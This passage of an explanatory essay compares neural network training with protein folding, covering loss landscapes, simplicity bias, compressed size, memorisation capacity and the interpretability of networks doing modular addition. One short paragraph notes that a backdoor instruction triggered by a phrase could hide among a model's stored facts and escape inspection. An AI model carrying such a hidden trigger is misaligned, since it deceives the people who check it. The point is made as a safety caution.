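In a simpler magnet without layers, small changes to the couplings are enough to create a preferred pattern. If 1,000 spins have random couplings with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix lie between about −2 and 2, and the glass temperature is 1. Hebb's rule for one pattern ξ, with a strength of 2, adds 2ξᵢξⱼ/1000 to each coupling. A single eigenvalue then appears at about 2.5, and the magnet settles into the pattern at a temperature of 2. Yet only 52.5 per cent of the couplings favour the pattern, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

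Barney and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained networks, where the main band of eigenvalues had the same distribution before and after training, but a few new eigenvalues appeared outside it. Training destroyed the glass, apparently by adding a weak bias shared by many couplings, and most of the individual conflicts may still be there. Similarly, the funnels of natural proteins appear to come more from extra good contacts than from a lack of bad ones.

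The main limitation is that this energy doesn't govern how the network computes. The network passes signals forward once, whereas in the magnet each spin also affects the layer before it. The calculation doesn't include an image either, so the preferred pattern isn't a response to any particular digit. Barney and colleagues speculate that the hidden order encodes the classification task. Their method also works only near the melting temperature, and more solutions could appear at lower temperatures. A network trained on random labels would be a useful control, because it might develop outlying eigenvalues too.

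### The shape of the loss landscape

Earlier researchers applied spin-glass theory to the loss as a function of the weights. Hodas and Stinis summarise a 2015 model by Anna Choromanska and colleagues, in which the number of local minima grows exponentially with network size but most minima perform about equally well on new data. In 2018 Marco Baity-Jesi and colleagues compared the dynamics of training with those of glassy systems. Many minima are less of a problem for a network than for a protein, because a protein usually needs one particular structure, while a network can use any weights that work.

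Many of the minima are also the same solution with its neurons in a different order. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their weights, moves the network to another point on the loss landscape but doesn't change what it computes. In a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, every solution has (50!)², or about 10¹²⁹, equivalent versions. So the whole landscape can't be a funnel with one bottom, although each minimum could have a funnel around it.

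Hodas and Stinis had such local funnels in mind, but their experiments, also on MNIST, measured the mutual information between the first and last hidden layers rather than the funnels themselves. Mutual information is how much knowing one layer's activity reduces uncertainty about the other's. In plain networks, it rose during training. In networks with a shortcut from the first hidden layer to the last, it started high and fell. In residual networks, which have shortcuts around every other layer, it rose and then fell, and the error dropped fastest while mutual information was high.

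Hodas and Stinis conclude that high mutual information shrinks the space that training has to search, by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of the mutual information times the number of layers. They give no derivation, and the measurements don't show the shape of the loss landscape. Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a simple computation from a complicated one, because it stays the same when either layer's activity is transformed reversibly, however elaborate the transformation.

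Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, measured barriers between solutions more directly. They trained four kinds of network on MNIST: a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a recurrent network that reads each image in 28 steps, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input. They trained each network from 75 random starting points with each of two methods and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. The methods were stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here estimates each step from a random batch of 64 images, and a quasi-Newton method, which uses all the images, estimates the curvature of the loss to choose a direction, then searches along it for the best step size.

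To find a low path between two solutions ωᵢ and ωⱼ, Yu and Morozov started with a straight line and bent it:

ω(t) = tωᵢ + (1 − t)ωⱼ + Σ bₙ sin(nπt),

where t runs from 0 to 1 and the sum has ten terms. The sine terms vanish at both ends, so the path always connects the two solutions. A computer adjusted the coefficients bₙ to lower the loss along the path while keeping it fairly short. The height of the barrier was the highest loss on the finished path.

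For 300 random pairs from each set of solutions, the barriers were lower between SGD solutions than between quasi-Newton solutions in every kind of network except the autoencoder. The quasi-Newton method reached a much lower training loss, but usually by overfitting, which means fitting details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. The autoencoder was the only network in which it didn't overfit strongly, and Yu and Morozov suggest that this explains the exception.

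These results fit the idea that noise steers training toward smoother regions, as it did for the evolving spins of Sakata and colleagues. But the two methods differ in noise, use of curvature and choice of step size, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. The measured barrier heights are upper limits, since a lower path may exist. Two solutions separated by a barrier may also be the same network with its neurons reordered, so a barrier doesn't show that they compute differently.

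A comparison with shuffled labels gives better evidence that the task shapes the landscape. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) tracks the curvature of the loss as a classifier with about 270,000 parameters is trained. With the true labels, training moved many directions from moderate to very low curvature, so more combinations of weights could vary without much effect on the loss. With shuffled labels, the network still fitted its training data perfectly, but moderate and high curvatures became more common and the very lowest became rarer. Learning a real regularity left the weights freer to vary than memorising did, much as a funneled protein tolerates more mutations than a random chain. This is also relevant to description length, because loosely constrained weights need not be specified precisely.

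### Many networks, one path

Training may also be simple in that networks follow similar paths through a small number of dimensions. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions instead of their weights. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using 2,296 configurations that differed in architecture, size, training method and random starting weights, among other things. Snapshots during training gave 151,407 models.

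The distance between two models with predicted probabilities p and q was

d = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √[pₙ(c) qₙ(c)],

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. It is zero if the models make identical predictions. A model that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 is about 1.15 from one that is certain of every correct answer.

The predictions for 50,000 training images have 450,000 dimensions, but a map with three dimensions preserved 76 per cent of the structure in the distances, and one with 50 dimensions preserved 98 per cent. On test images the figures were 63 and 95 per cent. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design, but faster. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined the same path when they were then trained on the true ones.

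Mao and colleagues also defined a measure of progress that resembles Q. They took the shortest route from complete ignorance to the correct answers and found the point on it closest to the network's predictions. Progress is that point's position along the route, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in training error and 88 per cent of the variation in test error. That is less impressive than Q's success with folding times, because progress and error both measure how close the predictions are to the correct labels.

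The shared path seems to come mostly from the task. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that linear models follow similar low-dimensional paths, and uses them to work out why. According to its published version, *Analytical characterization of sloppiness in neural networks* (2026), the path's shape depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the input correlations fall off, how large the correct outputs are compared with the starting weights, and how many steps training takes. The squared error of a linear model is a bowl with no traps, so these models follow low-dimensional paths even though training has no conflict to remove. A low-dimensional path is therefore poor evidence that training has removed conflict.

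### Does gradient descent happen in a tiny subspace?

Researchers disagree more about whether the weights themselves move in only a few dimensions. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. For a classifier with k classes, the loss typically curves sharply in about k directions and is nearly flat in the rest. After a short period of training, nearly all of the gradient lay in the subspace spanned by the sharply curved directions, and this subspace changed little afterwards. Gur-Ari and colleagues inferred that learning may take place mostly within it.

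The same pattern appeared when the labels were random. One measure of how much of the gradient lies in the steep directions was 0.86 for a fully connected network trained on random labels and about 0.96 with real labels. So even if the inference were right, the pattern would be weak evidence that the network had learned anything simple.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the inference by changing the updates partway through training. When they kept only the part of each update in the steep directions, the loss stopped falling, even in a convolutional network that had reached only about 53 per cent accuracy. When they removed that part and kept the small remainder, training continued as well as before.

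Song and colleagues explain the result by comparing the landscape to a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently downward. Their example is the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is 10 along x and 1 along y, so x accounts for 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5. Random batches keep pushing the weights a little way up the valley walls, and most of each update brings them back down. When they used all the training data for every step and kept the steps small, the gradient no longer pointed in the steep directions.

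Later work supports this account. Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, prove that, for quadratic losses whose curvature differs enough between steep and flat directions, some step sizes make updates in the steep directions raise the expected loss while updates in the flat directions lower it. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that networks trained only in the flat directions from the start are often at least as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, but training frequently becomes unstable with large steps. In *BSFA*'s experiments (2025), the size of the steep part of each update mainly affected stability, and the size of the flat part mainly affected speed.

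Training can still succeed in a small space if the directions are chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) classifies directions by how a small change in the starting weights along them affects the final weights. Restricting training to about 750 directions in which such changes grow, or about 1,000 in which they shrink, did little harm to the final test loss. Training restricted to the remaining directions made no progress. Song and colleagues mention another group that trained a small image classifier in 15 dimensions, found from the path of an earlier training run, without losing accuracy.

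Fifteen numbers are a short description only for someone who already has the 15 directions. Each direction is a list as long as the full set of weights, so storing them all separately takes about 15 times as much space as storing the trained network. Even a path with a short description would lead only to a set of weights, and someone would still have to work out what those weights compute. The shared path in predictions has a similar limitation, because Braun and colleagues showed that networks with identical outputs can have very different hidden activity.

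### Physical networks that do have an energy

Some trainable networks are physical objects, such as sets of springs or electrical resistors, and these do settle by minimising a physical quantity. *The Physical Effects of Learning* (Stern, Liu and Balasubramanian, 2023) describes two linked landscapes. For a spring network, the first is the elastic energy as a function of the joints' positions, and the network minimises this energy when someone applies a force. The second is the error in the network's response as a function of the springs' stiffnesses, and training reduces this error. A resistor network minimises the power it dissipates, and training adjusts its conductances. These physical networks fit the analogy between training and evolution much more closely than an ordinary classifier does.

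Training compares two states. In the free state, only the input force acts on the network. In the clamped state, a weak extra force nudges the output toward the correct value. Each spring then changes its stiffness according to the difference between the two states, using only information available at that spring. When the nudge is very weak, these changes together approximate gradient descent on the error. Researchers have trained resistor networks in the laboratory to classify data, and spring networks to move in chosen ways.

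For weak forces, the change in the positions is

x − x₀ = H⁻¹F,

where x₀ is the resting state, F is the force and H is the Hessian of the physical energy. Each eigenvector of H is a mode, a pattern of movement with its own stiffness, and soft modes respond most. Suppose a force pushes equally on ten modes with a stiffness of 1. Each contributes a tenth of the squared response. If training lowers the stiffness of one mode to 0.1, that mode moves ten times as far and contributes 92 per cent. One coordinate then describes most of the response.

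Stern and colleagues found that training has this kind of effect in general. The softest modes became softer and lined up with the task, the response involved fewer dimensions, and the network reacted more strongly to random forces. Similarly, in models of allosteric proteins, a few soft modes carry most of the movement from one site to another.

*Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024) reports that between two and ten soft modes captured nearly all of the measured response for four kinds of task. The published version, *Microscopic Imprints of Learned Solutions in Tunable Networks* (Guzman, Martins and colleagues, 2025), adds that the most responsive connections tend to be the ones that matter most for the task, and that their conductances give some insight into how the network performs it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a short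 description of a trained computation.

It is still not evidence that training removes frustration. Near its resting state, a network with weak inputs has a bowl-shaped energy with a single minimum, so it has no competing traps before or after training. Training changes the shape of the bowl. Stern and colleagues note that other mechanisms, such as switching among several stable states, become relevant when inputs are stronger. A spring network with many stable shapes would be a better test, because researchers could count its traps before and after training and check whether the same few coordinates still predicted its response.

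## Does training favour short descriptions?

A network can have a short description even if training leaves most of its internal conflicts in place. One possible reason is simplicity bias, the tendency to produce simple outputs more often than complex ones. Neural networks have this bias before training, because many more weight settings give simple functions than complex ones.

### How many weight settings give each function

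The smallest example is a single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1. The neuron multiplies the inputs by two weights, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, the neuron has 27 settings. Two such inputs allow 16 possible functions, since each of the four input pairs can give either output.

| Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 | Settings that give this function |
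|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Each of eleven others, such as 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

A random choice among the 27 settings gives a constant output 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random choice among the 16 functions.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain the general principle with monkeys at typewriters. On a typewriter with M keys, a monkey types any particular string of 1,000 digits with probability 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a program, 21 keystrokes are enough to print "01" 500 times, so this string appears with probability at least 1/M²¹. A string without a pattern has no such short program.

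Algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of programs, turns this into a bound. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an output x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute it in general, so researchers estimate it by compressing the output. If a map has many more inputs than outputs and a short description of its own, then random inputs produce x with probability

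P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. With a = 1, making the description 30 bits shorter raises the ceiling on the probability about a billionfold.

The bound only limits how common an output can be, so a simple output can still be rare. The function 0, 1, 1, 0 in the table is easy to describe (exactly one input is 1), but no setting produces it. With more inputs, this function becomes parity, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. A programmer can write parity in one line, but it isn't always simple for a network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites proofs that some networks fail to learn it, as well as noisy data sets on which transformers fail because their simplicity bias is so strong.

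### How strong the bias has to be

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the bias in a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, ten layers of 40 neurons, and one output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a string of 128 bits specifies the function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Mingard and colleagues drew random weights 100 million times and estimated each function's complexity from how well its string compressed.

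They also varied the strength of the bias. With tanh neurons, whose output levels off for large inputs, drawing the weights from a wider bell curve makes the network more chaotic and its functions more complex. They compared a standard deviation of 1, which gives a bias similar to the one in widely used ReLU networks, with a standard deviation of 8.

The chaotic network produced mostly complex functions, even though its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This is because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−aK), their total probability is proportional to 2^((1−a)K). With a = 1, every level of complexity is equally likely. With a = 0.8, functions with a complexity of 100 bits are together about 65,000 times as likely as those with 20 bits. The network with the narrower weights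 was close to a = 1.

This difference persisted after training. Mingard and colleagues trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one at random would do no better than chance on the test half. On simple target functions, the strongly biased network made far fewer test errors than the chaotic one, which usually learned a function more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. Networks trained on images of digits and objects showed the same pattern, although they were too large for a full calculation.

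These results suggest that a frustrated neural network can still have outputs that are easy to describe, whereas in a protein a simple description goes with low frustration. Barney and colleagues built a magnet from a network's weights. Random weights make this magnet a spin glass, so an untrained network is about as frustrated as a random chain. Yet random weights often produce a very simple function. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

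Complexity here means the complexity of the list of outputs. A network could produce a simple list in a roundabout way, as Braun and colleagues showed with linear networks, so a short program that matches the outputs may not describe how the network computes them.

### Simple shapes in evolution

Evolution shows a similar bias even when simplicity brings no advantage. Johnston and colleagues simulated square tiles that stick together along matching edges, as a model of proteins that assemble into larger complexes. A genome specified the edges of 16 kinds of tile, and selection favoured any shape made of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all equally fit. The 17 most symmetric make up about one in 770,000 of the possible shapes but about 30 per cent of those that evolved.

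Symmetric shapes repeat the same few edges, so they constrain less of the genome and more genomes produce them. Random mutation therefore produces them much more often, and selection can act only on the shapes mutation produces. The frequency with which each shape evolved closely matched its frequency among random genomes.

Natural molecules show the same pattern. Among known complexes of six proteins, the most common arrangements need few distinct contact surfaces. RNA molecules of 30 units can form about three million patterns of paired units, but only 17,603 of these occur in a database of natural RNAs. The common ones are mostly simple, and their frequencies in the database have a correlation of 0.71 with their frequencies among random sequences. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, which are simple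 computer models of how bodies develop, but says that evidence from real development will probably be harder to obtain.

Johnston and colleagues compare their results with the training of neural networks. In both cases, as in the abundance explanation for protein funnels, the property is common among the candidates, so it needs little selection. But a symmetric complex or a simple RNA pattern need not fold along a smooth funnel.

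### Random labels and what the data add

Simplicity bias doesn't force a network to learn something simple. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that image classifiers that do well on ordinary data can also memorize randomly assigned labels. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite this as a striking demonstration that a network's capacity is a poor guide to its performance on new data. No rule can replace a list of random labels, so a network with low training loss may have learned something with a short description or a very long one.

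The data decide which. According to Mingard and colleagues, the probability of ending up with a function after training on m examples is roughly proportional to

P(f) × (1 − ε)^m,

where P(f) is its probability under random weights and ε is the fraction of all inputs that it gets wrong. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 random examples. More data thus eliminate functions that are simple but wrong, and the survivors have a complexity close to that of the target. When Mingard and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the labels on digit images with wrong ones, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank.

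This formula ignores gradient descent and treats training as a search among random weights. Pakman and colleagues tested how far that is justified. Their networks had weights of only +1 or −1, and they used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings combine a perfect training score with each level of test accuracy. The table gives their results for one network of about 76,000 weights on the MNIST digits:

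| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random weights that fit (%) | Test accuracy, gradient descent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 |

Guessing would give 10 per cent, so most of the ability to generalise from 600 images comes from the architecture and the data. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the data grow. Here the gap in accuracy did shrink, from 30 percentage points with 30 images to 13.5 with 600. But the advantage grew when measured by the ratio of errors, because the random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On pictures of clothing, the same ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent evidently adds something to what the architecture and data provide, though test accuracy doesn't show whether it is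 extra simplicity.

### Weight decay and noise

Most real training also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that in one kind of network, small weights and short programs amount to nearly the same thing. The network is a transformer that applies the same block repeatedly, and its weights are multiples of a fixed step. In the simplest case, where every non-zero weight equals one step, the theorem gives the smallest number of non-zero weights that can compute a function f:

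number of weights ≈ K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The logarithm appears because a non-zero weight carries information mainly through its position, and specifying one of N positions takes about log₂ N bits. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long programs, but if it is already accurate at a million bits, a function whose shortest program is that long needs about 50,000 non-zero weights.

Musat's theorem compares the best possible networks, which training may not find. It also requires a looped architecture, which most current models don't have. Networks with random weights don't share the property. When very wide looped networks have random weights, either almost none have small weights or almost all never produce an output.

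Noise in the weights limits complexity by reducing their usable precision, whereas weight decay reduces their range. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) treats the capacity of a weight as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. A weight between 0 and 1 with a precision of 0.001 can hold about ten bits. Weight decay that halves the range removes one bit. Noise that blurs the weight to a precision of 0.01 removes 3.3 bits, because the network can't use details smaller than the noise. Weight decay alone often leaves a network hard to compress, perhaps because small weights can still hold fine detail.

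Noise also produced the funnels in Sakata and colleagues' spin simulations. Noise in the weights made hidden activity reflect the task in Braun and colleagues' linear networks. These results make noise the best candidate for a pressure that both reduces conflict and shortens descriptions, but no experiment described here measured both effects in the same network.

### Compressed size during training

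DeMoss and colleagues tracked description length during grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later and rather suddenly, learns the general rule. Their small transformers learned arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. The network saw 20 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. Listing the answers to those takes about 17,000 bits, while a program for the rule needs perhaps a few hundred.

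Compressing the raw weights revealed almost nothing, because they are full of random detail left over from their starting values and the training steps. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplified each network before running an ordinary file compressor. They rounded its weights and replaced its weight matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the training loss by more than 1. The compressed files were 30 to 40 times smaller than without the simplification.

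The networks' compressed size rose while they memorised the examples and fell as they began to generalise. Networks trained without regularisation, such as weight decay or noise, also memorised the examples, but their compressed size stayed high and they never generalised.

The size of the fall depends partly on the method. Besides using weight decay and noise, the training penalised complicated weight matrices, and the compression simplifies those same matrices. A cruder measure that only rounded the weights didn't detect the fall in networks trained on addition and subtraction with weight decay alone. The permitted change in loss is also large, since an increase of 1 cuts the typical probability of the right answer to 37 per cent of its previous value. But the rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances, and the penalty doesn't explain why the fall coincided with generalisation.

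Large language models behave differently. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects description length with the shape of the loss landscape through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings do the same thing. Near a trained solution, the volume of weight space in which the loss rises by less than ε shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε decreases, where λ is the learning coefficient, so specifying a point in that region takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits.

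For example, with the loss x² + y², the region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. With the loss x², y can take any value and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. At a tolerance of 2⁻¹⁰, the first solution takes about ten bits to specify and the second about five. Simplicity bias rests on the same counting, in which a solution that occupies more of weight space has a shorter description.

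Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ at successive stages of training for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They also rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of bits needed per weight to stay within that limit rose almost exactly in line with λ (R² = 0.98 for the models they highlight). This agreement is useful support for the estimates of λ, which are sensitive to technical settings and probably differ from the true values.

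Both λ and the bits needed increased as training went on, so the language models became harder to compress, whereas the arithmetic networks eventually became easier to compress. A likely reason is that one rule can replace the whole list of sums, while a language model keeps storing more because its large body of text can't be reduced that way.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) finds that large language models first expand their representations of text and then slowly compress them toward a theoretical optimum, though models with fewer than seven billion parameters struggle to do so late in training. This does not contradict the result of Urdshals and colleagues, because the compression concerns how much the model's activity retains about its input, while they measured how precisely the weights must be specified. A model can discard more detail from each sentence while its weights hold more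 knowledge about the world.

### The floor set by stored facts

The unrelated facts a network has memorised limit how short a complete description of it can be. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers can store by training them on random sequences, which contain nothing to generalise from. The amount memorised rose with the size of the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

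A model with 10⁹ parameters could therefore hold 3.6 × 10⁹ random bits, or 450 megabytes. Random content has practically no shorter description, since fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits. At 16 bits per weight the model takes 16 × 10⁹ bits, so even a perfect description of a model filled with random bits could be at most about 4.4 times shorter. Shrinking a model to a quarter of its size isn't yet evidence that its computation is simple, because a description of a model filled with random bits could be that short too.

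The figure depends on what the model stores and how it learned it:

| What the model memorised | Bits per parameter | Content of 10⁹ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Invented facts, each seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB |
| Invented facts, each seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB |
| Random labels, in a different set-up | 0.78 | 98 MB |

The second and third figures come from experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, which *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) summarises. The last is from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). All the figures are amounts that training achieved, so the true capacity could be higher. Greater numerical precision adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled the bits in each weight from 16 to 32, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

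A language model may store less than its capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated capacity from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with a billion is an extrapolation. On real text, their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they began to generalise. But Morris and colleagues count any knowledge shared with a stronger model trained on more text as generalisation. This includes a city's founding date that appears in thousands of documents, although no rule predicts the date. The floor for a real model is therefore probably below 3.6 bits per parameter, but the drop in memorisation doesn't show how far below.

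How much a model knows is much easier to predict than which facts it knows. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that factual recall varies predictably with a model's size and with how often a topic appears. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they recall. The random chains of Chuang and colleagues were similar in that their total free energy was nearly the same for every sequence, but each froze into its own shape.

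### Separating the facts from the procedure

Even a model full of stored facts may use them in a way that takes few bits to describe. For example, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) repeats Allen-Zhu and Li's kind of experiment and counts about 47.6 bits for each invented person, excluding the name. At two bits per parameter, a model with 10⁹ parameters could store that much about roughly 42 million people. It could answer a question about any of them by the same procedure of finding the name, finding the attribute and outputting it.

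Suppose, for illustration, that this procedure took ten million bits. The full description would be only about eight times shorter than the weights. The procedure alone would be 1,600 times shorter than the weights, and adding more people would lengthen the list but not the procedure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalises a similar division in data, between random content and the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn.

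The protein description has the same two parts, a long contact map supplied once and a short value of Q for each conformation. The minimum description length set by facts is therefore no objection to the analogy, as long as the claim is only that the procedure is short.

However, it doesn't supply evidence for that claim. The contact map is separate from Q and anyone can read it off the native structure, whereas a network's weights may hold facts and procedure together. The measurements of capacity and compressed size give only totals, so they don't show how much belongs to facts and how much to procedure. Even a very short procedure might be simple because of the architecture or a simple rule in the data, rather than because training removed conflict.

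The division also has a drawback for safety. An instruction to behave differently when a certain phrase appears might take only a few hundred bits, and it could be stored among billions of bits of other content. Someone who checked the procedure but not the list would miss it.

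## Can a trained network's computation be written down briefly?

To find out whether a network's procedure is short, researchers have to write it down and check it against the network. They have come closest with small networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the same task DeMoss and colleagues used.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a transformer with one attention layer and one block of 512 neurons. It had trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and learned to do nearly all the others. It places each number on a circle and adds by turning, as the hand of a clock does. It uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. On circle k, the number a sits at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113, so adding 113 leads back to the same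 point. The calculation has four steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activities, supplies the sine and cosine of w_k a and w_k b.
2. The attention layer and the neurons combine them into the position of the sum. With x and y for the two angles, they use the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for the sine.
3. The output weights compare this position with the position of every possible answer c, which gives c a score of cos(w_k(a + b − c)).
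4. The network adds up the scores from all the circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Take 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. On the circle with frequency 14, the number 50 sits at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. Together they make 398.2°, or 38.2° after a full turn, which is where 17 sits. But 25 is only 3.2° away and scores almost as well, so one circle isn't enough. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

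| Frequency | Answer 17 (correct) | Answer 18 | Answer 25 | Answer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| **Total** | **5** | **−2.0** | **1.4** | **2.6** |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does.

The network gives 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of their variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with this sum, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5 per cent therefore seems to be noise rather than an overlooked part of the method.

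They also changed the network directly. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The five sines and five cosines correspond to ten directions in the activity of the neurons. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

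These ten numbers are good order parameters. They depend only on the sum, so the network treats all 113 pairs with the same sum nearly alike, much as a funneled protein treats conformations with the same Q. They also make the description much shorter. Based on its published dimensions, the network has about 227,000 weights, which take 3.6 million bits at 16 bits each. Choosing five frequencies out of 56 takes 22 bits, and specifying their strengths takes about 80 more. Finding the ten numbers inside the network also requires the ten directions, each a list of 512 values, which adds about 82,000 bits. The total is still more than 40 times shorter than the weights.

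The task suits this treatment unusually well because one rule covers every input. The networks needed weight decay or another form of regularisation to generalise, as in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments.

### Different versions of the method

Networks trained with other settings can add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reviews the versions that earlier researchers found. The one described above is called the clock. In another, called the pizza, the attention layer averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles.

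For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the average lies inside the circle, in the direction 19.1° and 0.63 of the way from the centre to the edge. For 8 and 9, which also add up to 17, it lies in the same direction but 0.93 of the way out. Pairs with the same sum therefore look different halfway through a pizza network, and a description of that stage needs more than the sum. Some networks contain both versions. The simplest networks, with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, use all 56 frequencies, while transformers use only a few.

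McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks use one general method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, remainders for small divisors can determine a larger number. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The number 113 is prime, so it can't be factored into smaller divisors as 91 can. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active only for answers in one part of its circle, which narrows the possibilities. Several frequencies together identify the answer.

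They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the divisor. For a divisor of 113, their formula gives at least even odds that 12 random frequencies put the right answer ahead by half the maximum score. For a divisor ten times as large, 17 are enough. The trained network does better than this guarantee, since its five frequencies give a lead of 2.4 out of 5. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric structure in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

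The general method covers more networks than the clock but predicts less about each. It doesn't specify which frequencies a particular network uses or whether the network is a clock or a pizza, much as a random chain's composition doesn't specify the shape it freezes into.

### Explanations as proofs

A good statistical fit can hide failures on rare inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues therefore asked how much of a network's accuracy they could prove from an explanation of the network, and how long the proof had to be.

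They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The explanation is simple. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copies whichever number has the most weight. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39 and the others are much smaller, 40 gets about 77 per cent of the attention.

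A proof here consists of a general argument and a program that calculates a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy without an explanation of how it works, but an explanation makes shortcuts possible. For example, because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could show that the network is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers.

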